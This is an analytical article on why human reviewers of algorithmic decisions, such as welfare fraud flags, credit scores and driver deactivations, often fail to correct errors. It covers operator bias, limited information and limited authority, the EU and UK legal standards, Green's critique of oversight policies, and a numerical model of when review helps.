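# Operator bias, limited information and limited authority in human review of algorithmic decisions

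## What human intervention requires and what can prevent it

An algorithmic decision process uses a computed score, classification or recommendation to make or shape a decision about a person. Welfare agencies use such processes to select benefit claims for investigation, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, insurers to approve or refuse treatment, and employers to rank applicants. The computation may come from a machine-learning model or a short list of fixed rules. Most of these processes also involve a frontline worker, such as a caseworker, judge, nurse, assessor or claims reviewer, who handles the individual case. Organisations often promise the decision subject (the person the decision is about) that this worker can step in when the algorithm gets a case wrong, and some laws require them to.

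In an invented case, a woman receives housing benefit and works irregular shifts at a warehouse. Halfway through the year, the warehouse company changes its legal name, and the payroll data now list the same wages under both names. The benefits agency's fraud software compares those data with the income she declared, treats the two names as two employers, counts her wages twice and marks her claim as high risk. The flag goes to a caseworker. The claimant has done nothing wrong, but the caseworker is probably the only person who could discover that before her payments stop.

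### Advice, approval and later review

The caseworker's options depend on the role the agency gives her. If the flag is advice, she decides the claim herself and the score is one item in the file. If the agency requires her approval, the software drafts a suspension that takes effect only when she signs it. If the review happens after the fact, the payment has already stopped, and someone examines the decision because the claimant complained or the agency checks a sample.

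Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish such arrangements by whether the process can produce a decision without the person. She is a "gate" if it cannot, and a "switch" if it runs by default and she can stop or change it. Advice and approval both make the caseworker a gate. Software that suspends the payment at midnight unless she objects makes her a switch, even if her screen looks much the same. If she is off sick and a flag goes unread, it has no effect when she is a gate but takes effect when she is a switch.

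Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every case is a necessary part of the process, but provides no oversight if they do so without judging any of the cases. Human review can also fail when a system only gives advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision becomes in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It recommends that organisations presume this is happening wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations.

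By the time a decision is reviewed after the fact, the claimant may already have missed her rent. The EDPS adds that where the agency checks only a sample, errors in the remaining cases may never be found. But later review can also lead to changes in the system that the caseworker cannot make. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at many outputs together and then retrain or redesign the system. The caseworker can correct the renamed-employer error for one claimant, but correcting it for the others requires someone with access to the matching rule.

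### Why a person stays in the process

The agency could have let the software stop payments on its own. The best-known account of why public bodies keep people at this point, and leave them room to decide, is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning freedom to decide a case on its circumstances instead of by a fixed rule. Examples include teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. An insurer's claims reviewer does similar work but falls outside the definition. Together, these employees' separate decisions become the agency's actual policy, regardless of its written rules. Lipsky argues that discretion survives mainly because the situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format and because many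 of them call for a response to a particular person. He adds that discretion also supports the worker's self-regard and the client's belief that the worker can help.

The public wants these workers to be impartial and apply the same rule to every claimant, but it also wants what Lipsky calls "compassion for special circumstances and flexibility in dealing with them". These demands conflict, and reformers limit discretion at some times and widen it at others. A fraud score encourages uniform treatment, while the caseworker's power to override it (to depart from what the algorithm recommended or decided) restores some flexibility.

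Workers can use that well or badly, and Lipsky gives examples of both. Rules once barred US Veterans Administration hospitals from treating outpatients, except people awaiting admission. Doctors apparently listed patients they never expected to admit as awaiting admission, so that they could give the treatment they thought right. When the administration legalised outpatient care, those lists shrank. In 1968, the Boston housing authority adopted a rule to integrate its projects racially by offering applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to keep favouring their traditional clientele, elderly poor whites, told them how to get their applications treated as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing, and the integration plan failed.

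The case for letting a worker depart from the algorithm is strongest where she has private information, meaning relevant facts that are unavailable to the algorithm. The caseworker, for example, can get such facts by telephoning the warehouse.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, gave an early explanation of why people who supervise automated systems are nonetheless in a bad position. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate whatever he can and leave them the tasks he could not work out how to automate, so people get the hardest work. Automation then makes that work harder, because the easy tasks kept operators in practice and aware of what the process was doing. Bainbridge also called monitoring an impossible task. If a computer applies a fully specified rule faster than people can, and to more variables,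 reviewers cannot check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the agency installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear what "acceptable" should mean.

Much of this also applies to the benefits office. A caseworker who once assessed every claim and now sees only flagged ones will gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary claim with messy income looks like. The problem of the impossible task applies less well, because it arises when the monitor has only the material the machine has already processed. The caseworker can phone for more information, so she can check a claim if she gets as far as trying.

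### The steps of a correction

For the claimant to keep her benefit, five things have to happen.

1. The caseworker notices that something may be wrong. She treats "high risk" as a statement that could be false.
2. She obtains the facts: the payslips, the payroll entries behind the flag, an explanation from the claimant or the employer.
3. She judges correctly. Two company names and identical wages on identical dates mean one job, not a hidden second one.
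4. The agency allows her to change the result, and the change sticks.
5. She is willing to make it, although it may cost her an hour, an argument with her manager or a worse position against her targets.

The claimant needs all five. Better training on how the software works won't help her if the caseworker has no override button, and the button won't help if nobody opens the payslips.

Four obstacles can interrupt this sequence. Limited understanding mainly affects the first step and, to a lesser extent, the third. Limited information stops the second step, and limited authority stops the fourth. Operator bias can enter at the first, third or fifth step, which is partly why it is hard for outsiders to identify.

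### Not knowing the case and not knowing the system

A caseworker has limited information when she lacks facts about the case or the reasons for a particular output. She has limited understanding when she does not know how the system works in general, what it leaves out or how often it errs. She can have either problem without the other, though people tend to confuse them because both involve a lack of knowledge.

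Suppose the reviewer knows the software well and has seen it make mistakes with renamed companies. If her screen shows only "high risk", with no reason, and she has no access to the payroll data, she may suspect an error but be unable to find it. Now suppose the screen lists both employers, the dates and the wages, but nobody has told her that the software treats each company name as a separate employer. She takes "two employers" as a fact and has no reason to doubt it, even though the screen shows everything she needs to find the error.

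The two caseworkers also need different remedies. The EDPS distinguishes local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, from global explanations, which describe how a system generally behaves. A local explanation would help the first caseworker and a global one the second. Neither is a complete remedy, because explanations usually describe routine behaviour and may leave out the unusual cases where the system fails, and a tidy explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. Practice on known errors might help the second caseworker more, though it would not give the first caseworker access to the payroll data. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends showing reviewers system mistakes during training so that they recognise them later.

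Lack of time also limits a reviewer's information. A caseworker with four minutes per flag cannot read the records, even if she has access to all of them.

### Leaning one way

Operator bias is a worker's tendency to favor or oppose a particular outcome, a group of people or the algorithm itself. The caseworker might think that most claimants cheat, distrust people with foreign names, or be reluctant to stop anyone's rent money whatever the evidence. Lipsky attributes such attitudes to the job rather than to upbringing. An agency expects its workers to respond to people as individuals, but gives them so many cases that they can only get through them by relying on routines and stereotypes. The content of those stereotypes may come from society's prejudices. If Lipsky is right, hiring more open-minded caseworkers and giving them the same caseload will achieve little.

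Automation bias is following a system's output, or failing to act because it gave no alert, when available evidence points the other way. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, includes the definition researchers quote most often, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation*, a report to NASA on computer aids of the kind pilots use, Skitka distinguishes the two errors that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The caseworker makes an omission error if she passes a claim with an obviously forged payslip because no flag appeared. She makes a commission error if she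 follows a flag and suspends the warehouse worker's benefit even though the payslips are in the file.

Operators don't have to be lazy to develop automation bias. Sterz and colleagues note that it is most likely with systems that work well, since it is rational for operators to attend to other things when the system's flags are nearly always right. The habit grows stronger because nothing bad happens for a while.

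The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, for rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. They argue that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. A caseworker who caught the renamed-employer error last month might dismiss every flag of that type this month, including the true ones. The term does not cover someone who ignores a bad algorithm, or who overrides a good one because she has learned a fact it lacked.

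A worker can also follow the algorithm when it agrees with what they already believe and ignore it when it does not, which is called selective adherence. A caseworker who distrusts people with foreign names could accept flags on those claimants and look for reasons to dismiss flags on everyone else. Her override rate, the share of outputs she changes, might still look normal.

### Having the power to change the result

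A worker has limited authority when the organisation forbids her to change the output, gives her no means to change it, or effectively discourages her from changing it. The first two are easy to recognise. Sterz and colleagues describe a less visible form, "pseudo-options", in which a person seems able to influence the system but makes no relevant difference. For example, a caseworker presses "clear flag", but the overnight run restores the flag.

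Whether discouragement counts as a lack of authority is more contentious. If clearing a flag takes a written justification and accepting it takes one click, the caseworker can still clear it but has a reason not to. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain a decision may make a reviewer more attentive, but may also distort her intentions, since she might let an error stand to avoid filing a report. The EDPS discusses fear of the consequences as a lack of authority. That reading seems more useful in practice because it directs attention to whoever can change the reporting requirement, which the caseworker cannot do.

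### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, take the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that a person is effective at oversight if and only if she meets four conditions.

Causal power is the overseer's ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what she could do about it and what would follow. Self-control means that she can decide on any available course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or work so dull that her mind wanders may prevent. Fitting intentions means that she wants to do the job properly. A racist who overrides an admissions system to disadvantage applicants of colour meets the other three conditions, but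 her oversight is still ineffective.

The obstacles line up with these conditions only roughly.

| Obstacle | Steps it mainly breaks | Condition it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Limited understanding | Noticing, judging | Epistemic access |
| Limited information | Obtaining the facts | Epistemic access |
| Operator bias | Noticing, judging, being willing | Fitting intentions; automation bias also weakens epistemic access and self-control |
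| Limited authority | Being allowed | Causal power; discouragement also works on intentions |

Two of the obstacles concern epistemic access, and they need different remedies. None of the obstacles corresponds to self-control, though it matters a good deal for a caseworker reviewing her sixtieth flag of the day. A caseworker can also lack fitting intentions without being prejudiced. If her agency expects her both to protect claimants from wrongful suspensions and to meet a target for recovered money, she faces a role conflict.

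The conditions are a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", since that varies with the setting. They take moral responsibility to consist in the first three conditions together, so in their view a person who lacks any of them is not responsible for the harm she failed to prevent. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without agency. The caseworker whose cleared flags come back overnight is in that position, because her name is on the suspension even though she could not have stopped it.

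## What laws, regulators and courts require of the human reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping their housing benefit would. The article binds both companies and public agencies. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

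A caseworker's involvement before a decision may keep it outside Article 22. If the claimant reaches her only afterwards, her review is one of the safeguards for a decision the article covers.

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in joint guidelines on the article. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the main passages, under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This standard covers limited authority directly and limited information and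 understanding in general terms, but it doesn't mention operator bias.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR treat a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. Unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, an organisation may fully automate it if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. These include rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026 (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

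The rights in Article 22C do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Oddly, the claimant with the renamed employer therefore has these rights if the agency's software suspends her benefit by itself, but not if a caseworker gives the flag real consideration and gets it wrong. In the second case she must rely on other law, such as a benefits appeal. Huq looks to the *Tameside* duty, an older rule of English public law that requires public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision. That duty addresses limited information however much of the process is automated.

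Fraud flags are harder to classify, because a flag only selects a claim for attention. A parliamentary paper of the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, summarises the data protection authority's advice of October 2024 on selection tools at the tax, benefits and customs offices. The authority considers automated risk selection lawful without a specific statute if, among other conditions, the agency uses it only to decide whether to do something like ask questions or collect information, and consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. On that reading, a flag is acceptable if it prompts the caseworker to telephone the warehouse, but not if it suspends the payment at midnight. The data protection authority evidently had doubts about existing practice. In a letter of August 2025, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025),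 it urged the tax authority to plan a check of its selection tools against Article 22.

### How courts have judged nominal review

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because its risk staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it, finding that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not established what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person. The ruling puts the burden on the organisation to show what its reviewers did and were able to do.

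The Dutch regulator later also fined Uber over driver deactivations. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites Article 22 and Article 13, which covers what organisations must tell people when collecting their data. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022. Drivers could be suspended automatically for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and deactivated permanently if their ratings stayed low. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that no human reviewed the deactivations and that Uber has appealed. On those facts, this case is easier than the Amsterdam case, where the dispute was over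 the quality of a review.

The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise the agency would fall outside Article 22 and the bank would usually be unable to explain how the score came about, which would leave a gap in protection.

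After *SCHUFA*, a bank employee's signature on a loan refusal does not settle whether Article 22 applies. But the court did not say how heavily the bank must rely on the credit score, and the case concerned contracts with private companies. The judgment could also apply to a benefits agency whose staff accept nearly every fraud flag, although the staff could point to the inquiries they make after a flag.

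An Austrian administrative court ruled in 2023 that an organisation must train and instruct its staff so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The case concerned the Austrian employment service's system for assessing job seekers.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh its interests against those of the person seeking the explanation. The ruling gives reviewers no rights, but an organisation that can explain a score to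 an applicant can also explain it to its own staff, so it has less justification for showing them only "high risk".

### Authority, information, understanding and bias in the detailed rules

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about what the person needs. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many systems for deciding on public benefits, hiring and credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

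- understand the system's capacities and limits;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring.

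Someone who monitors a process that runs unless stopped, and who can stop it, may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. The individual decisions would still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody took part in making them. Article 14 also focuses on what overseers are able to do. A caseworker could have every capability it lists and still approve each flag in four seconds because her target requires that pace. The duty in Article 26 to give her "support" might cover that, but the act sets no minimum time per case.

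The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers these working conditions in more detail in guidance it issued as a draft for consultation in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the final version to 23 July 2025. The draft is not a binding rule or a checklist, and under it the outcome depends on the circumstances of each case.

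Formal permission to override a decision does not by itself give a reviewer enough authority. The draft gives the example of a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it is linked to the wrong person, but has never learned how to change anything in the system. The regulator also advises checking reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes. It treats workload as part of the same problem, but sets no standard time per case because the right amount depends on the decision.

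The authority wants reviewers to be free to consider facts that the algorithm did not process. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. For example, a misplaced comma might make an amount look exceptionally high and cause the algorithm to flag fraud, or an empty address field might produce a wrong result when the person has a protected address. The reviewer may need to contact the person, although the authority notes that this can be unwelcome and that privacy law limits what information the reviewer may collect.

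Understanding the algorithm means knowing roughly how it reaches a result, which factors it uses and how often it errs. The draft also includes knowledge of basic statistics. When a decision requires specialist knowledge, as in medicine, one person may not be able to master both the subject and the system, so the authority suggests using a team.

The advice on bias covers automation bias, algorithm aversion and the reviewer's own prejudices. A fraud score displayed in red can imply guilt, and a label such as "potential fraudster" can anchor the reviewer's judgment. To counter these effects, organisations can ask reviewers to decide some cases before they see the output, or mix randomly chosen people into the flagged cases so that reviewers cannot assume every case is suspicious. The authority also warns about pressure from the employer. In one example, an intermediary assessing insurance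 claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

| Source of the standard | Authority | Information | Understanding | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | Can change the decision | Considers all relevant data | "Competence" | No specific demand |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard, override or stop; has support | Can interpret the output | Knows capacities and limits; has training | Automation bias |
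| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Can override without fear of punishment | Can seek facts the algorithm lacks | Knows how the system works and how often it errs | Automation bias, aversion and the reviewer's own prejudice |

*Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies the idea to recruitment. It counts a person who makes the final decision on each candidate as meaningfully involved. Managers and psychologists who only help configure a model that scores candidates are not meaningfully involved in the scoring. The involvement must also cover every candidate, including those who score badly. Many employers would find this expensive, since they buy such tools to avoid reading the weaker applications.

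Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests two ways for an organisation to check whether its reviewers are doing any of this. The first is to count overrides, as a starting point for further investigation. Counting is easy, but a low count could mean either that reviewers are passive or that the system is accurate. The second, which is more informative, is to give reviewers deliberately wrong outputs and see whether they catch them. The benefits agency could plant ten renamed-employer errors among a month's flags. The authority recognises that such surveillance may make staff less willing to question the algorithm openly.

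In 2025 the EDPS listed six assumptions that lead organisations to rely on human oversight that doesn't work. Two are that the system will only encounter conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. But an eligibility system, for instance, does not escalate a claim with conflicting income records unless someone has built a mechanism for that. The other assumptions are that automation leaves human judgment unaffected, that supervision by a person means the decision is not automated, that operators have the authority to decide, and that people and machines together do better than either alone.

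The EDPS illustrates the assumption about authority with the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, applied to school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly concluded that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement, and that Parliament should clarify and strengthen the UK GDPR rules (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the output. Crick, a scientific adviser in the UK government writing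 in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's recommendations do not change the law by themselves.

American statutes vary more. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* puts two 2025 state laws in its most minimal category. Virginia's HB 1642 bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement", and Kentucky's SB 4 makes the need for human review depend on the risk or type of use. California's SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026, concerns employers' use of automated systems in disciplining and dismissing workers.

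### Green's survey of 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, one used in criminal justice and the other in child protection. He sorted them by the main principle each emphasises.

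Twenty of the 41 policies are laws or bills that restrict or regulate "solely" automated decisions, and many of these follow the GDPR. Twelve of the twenty explicitly let the decision subject ask for human intervention afterwards. Another fourteen policies stress discretion, including all ten on the American tools. For example, the developer of COMPAS, which estimates the likelihood that a defendant will be arrested again, encouraged staff to use professional judgment and override the score as appropriate. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" input. None defines the term precisely, but Green finds three common elements: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

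When Green was writing, half of the collected policies depended on a word that, at least read literally, a nominal reviewer would be enough to satisfy. The counts do not show how common each approach is among governments in general, because ten of the documents concern two disputed types of tool.

Green's main objection, which applies to all three groups, is that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight these policies depend on. People defer to wrong outputs, override correct ones, and often gain little from explanations. He acknowledges contrary evidence, including a study in which child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. If he is right about the general pattern, giving reviewers more authority will not help much, because they already have it in many high-stakes settings and often use it badly.

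This objection is strongest against the policies that emphasise discretion, since they rely on reviewers making good decisions when they are allowed to depart from the score. It is weaker against the newer Dutch guidance, which combines authority with access to facts, training, protected time and tests with planted errors. Whether this combination works still has to be tested, and some of its parts have a mixed record. Green notes, for example, that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

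### False security and the moral crumple zone

Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making bad algorithms acceptable. Officials can praise a system as more objective than people, then point to its human reviewers when someone criticises it. Austria's employment service did roughly this when it promoted its algorithm as precise but also called it a "second opinion" that needed human review.

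Green's fullest example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here. There is no reason to use a score if it may only accompany decisions that judges would have reached anyway, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

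The court did contradict itself in its reasoning about Loomis, but its general rule is easier to defend. A judge can give a score some weight, and even let it tip a close case, without treating it as decisive. But judges may not know how much a score has influenced them, so a rule limiting that influence is hard to follow and even harder to enforce.

Green's examples establish that officials and courts use human oversight to defend algorithms, but not that it leads governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject. *Loomis* comes closest to showing this, because the court made its approval conditional on judicial discretion. For the agencies, there is no comparison with what they would have done if they couldn't rely on a reviewer. Some might have dropped the tool, and others might have run it without review. "False security" is therefore a plausible account of how these rules work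 politically, but it has less direct evidence than Green's claim about reviewers' performance.

The related argument about blame draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, according to Elish, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

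Green applies the idea to a case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man based on an incorrect facial recognition match. The three technology companies involved blamed the human operators. The police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to buy a tool with that error rate or to use it in the US city with the largest share of Black residents.

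Oversight rules can hold the organisation responsible rather than the individual reviewer, as the GDPR does. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber, not an employee who failed to review a deactivation. It also states that responsibility should not rest with the reviewer alone. But whatever the regulator decides, the reviewer can still face internal discipline and public criticism. Putting her name on each decision makes it easier to blame her, particularly when there is no record of how much time she had or what the screen displayed.

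### Institutional oversight and the case for repairing review

Green proposes moving the main safeguard to before an agency adopts the system, an approach he calls institutional oversight. He does not want algorithms to run without a human.

In the first stage, the agency has to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm in the decision. Some uses are ruled out however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, relative to the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should make the decision without it. If the decision is rule-like and the algorithm is well tested, the decision can be mostly or wholly automated, and Green thinks too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the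 agency may add the algorithm only if research shows a benefit.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can do so. Green suggests testing this first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the practitioners who would use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency keeps monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. The second stage is public approval. A city department could take its report to the council, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish the proposal, collect comments and answer them.

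For the benefits agency, this would mean testing the fraud software and its caseworkers on realistic claims before stopping any payments. If the test claims included employers that change their names, they might expose the double counting for all claimants at once. But testers only include the complications they think of, so the tests could miss the problem, and the claimant would still need a caseworker who can correct her case. A council's approval can also become a formality if its members lack the time or expertise to challenge the agency's report.

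People who want to repair human review accept much of Green's diagnosis. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) says human review is no panacea and suggests how to use it effectively. The EDPS and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also start from how human review fails, then try to change the interface, the workload and the reviewer's position. Green himself thinks some improvement is likely and names promising methods, such as having people make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

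He doubts that such repairs will be enough. Reviewers would still face the impossible task Bainbridge described, and policies still require both consistency and flexibility without settling which should prevail. Even a perfect reviewer would not make an unjust system just. Catching every false match, for example, does not answer the objection that facial recognition expands surveillance. The Dutch authority similarly concedes that attention to the review process can hide the fact that a decision is itself unethical.

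The Dutch guidance advises agencies to test a system with reviewers before deployment and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Green would go further and forbid an agency to use the system until the public has approved and there is evidence that the review works. He presumes that human oversight is ineffective unless someone shows otherwise. That seems reasonable for a new system that can stop a family's income, because a mistake can cost the family its rent money, which is a worse loss than the savings an agency forgoes by waiting. It is harder to justify where existing human decisions are known to be poor, because waiting for proof leaves those in place.

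The UK committee draws on both approaches. It wants stronger rules on automated decisions, but also a ban on some uses of AI and prior approval for other systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

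## Formal models of when a human reviewer helps

Green doubts that training and better screens will make reviewers good enough to rely on, while the European regulators are more hopeful. How good a reviewer needs to be depends largely on how often the algorithm is wrong.

Suppose an algorithm sorts cases into two outcomes and gets a share *e* of them wrong. The reviewer doubts a share *d* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones, then changes a share *a* of the outputs she doubts. With only two outcomes, changing a wrong output corrects it and changing a right one creates an error. She therefore corrects a share *a·e·d* of all cases and spoils a share *a*·(1 − *e*)·*f*. If both kinds of error cost the same, review helps only if

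*e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

This condition does not depend on the share *a*, which limited authority reduces. The share affects how much good or harm the review does, but not which of the two it does.

If software gets 10% of 1,000 benefit claims wrong, it produces 100 wrong outputs and 900 right ones. Ruth, a caseworker, doubts 40% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. If half of her doubts lead to a change, she corrects 20 errors and creates 45, raising the total number of errors from 100 to 125. Her colleague Ines doubts 80% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones. If half of her doubts also lead to a change, she corrects 40 errors and creates 9, reducing the total from 100 to 69.

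| | Wrong outputs doubted | Right outputs doubted | Errors if half of the doubts lead to a change | Errors if all of them do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| Ruth | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 125 | 150 |
| Ines | 80 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 69 | 38 |

Ruth does better than chance, since she is four times as likely to doubt a wrong output as a right one. But right outputs are nine times as common, so that ratio would have to exceed nine for her reviews to reduce errors. Giving her full authority increases errors further, which illustrates Green's objection. Ruth would reduce errors if the software were wrong in 30% of cases. At an error rate of 2%, even Ines would increase them, from 20 to about 24 per 1,000 cases with full authority.

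When half of their doubts lead to a change, Ruth overrides 6.5% of outputs and Ines overrides 4.9%. These rates don't show that 31% of Ruth's overrides are right, compared with 82% of Ines's. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, review helps when more than half of the overrides are right. An agency can estimate this share by investigating a sample of overrides.

So far, Ruth has no way to check her doubts before acting on them. Suppose she gets access to the payroll records and time to telephone employers, and then changes 90% of the wrong outputs she doubts but only 10% of the right ones. She now corrects 36 errors and creates 9, which leaves 73 errors, although she is no better at noticing them. According to *Man and machine* (2026), some judges may beat an algorithm by using additional facts in this way.

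The shares *d* and *f* also tend to move together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. The theory separates how well people can tell two states apart (sensitivity) from how readily they report one of them (response bias). A manager who tells Ines to be more critical may change only her response bias. If she then doubts 90% of wrong outputs and 15% of right ones, she catches ten more errors, but with full authority she also overturns more right outputs, and the total number of wrong decisions rises from 38 to 145.

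### Bias and the direction of the error

A single pair of figures for *d* and *f* can conceal a caseworker's bias, because caseworkers with opposite biases can have the same pair. Suppose the software flags 200 of the 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and passes 800, 50 of them fraudulent. A caseworker who thinks most claimants cheat reviews all 1,000 claims. She doubts 5 of the 50 false flags, none of the 150 correct flags, 35 of the 50 missed frauds and 90 of the 750 honest claims that passed. A lenient colleague doubts 35 of the false flags, 90 of the correct flags, 5 of the missed frauds and none of the honest claims that passed.

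The suspicious caseworker and the lenient one both doubt 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, as Ruth does, and with full authority each leaves 150 errors. The suspicious caseworker leaves 135 wrongful suspensions and 15 undetected frauds, while the lenient one leaves 15 wrongful suspensions and 135 undetected frauds. The claimant with the renamed employer has a one in ten chance of a correction from the suspicious caseworker and a seven in ten chance from the lenient one. To detect this bias, an agency has to measure *d* and *f* separately for flagged and unflagged claims. To detect prejudice against people with foreign names, it has to measure them separately for that group too.

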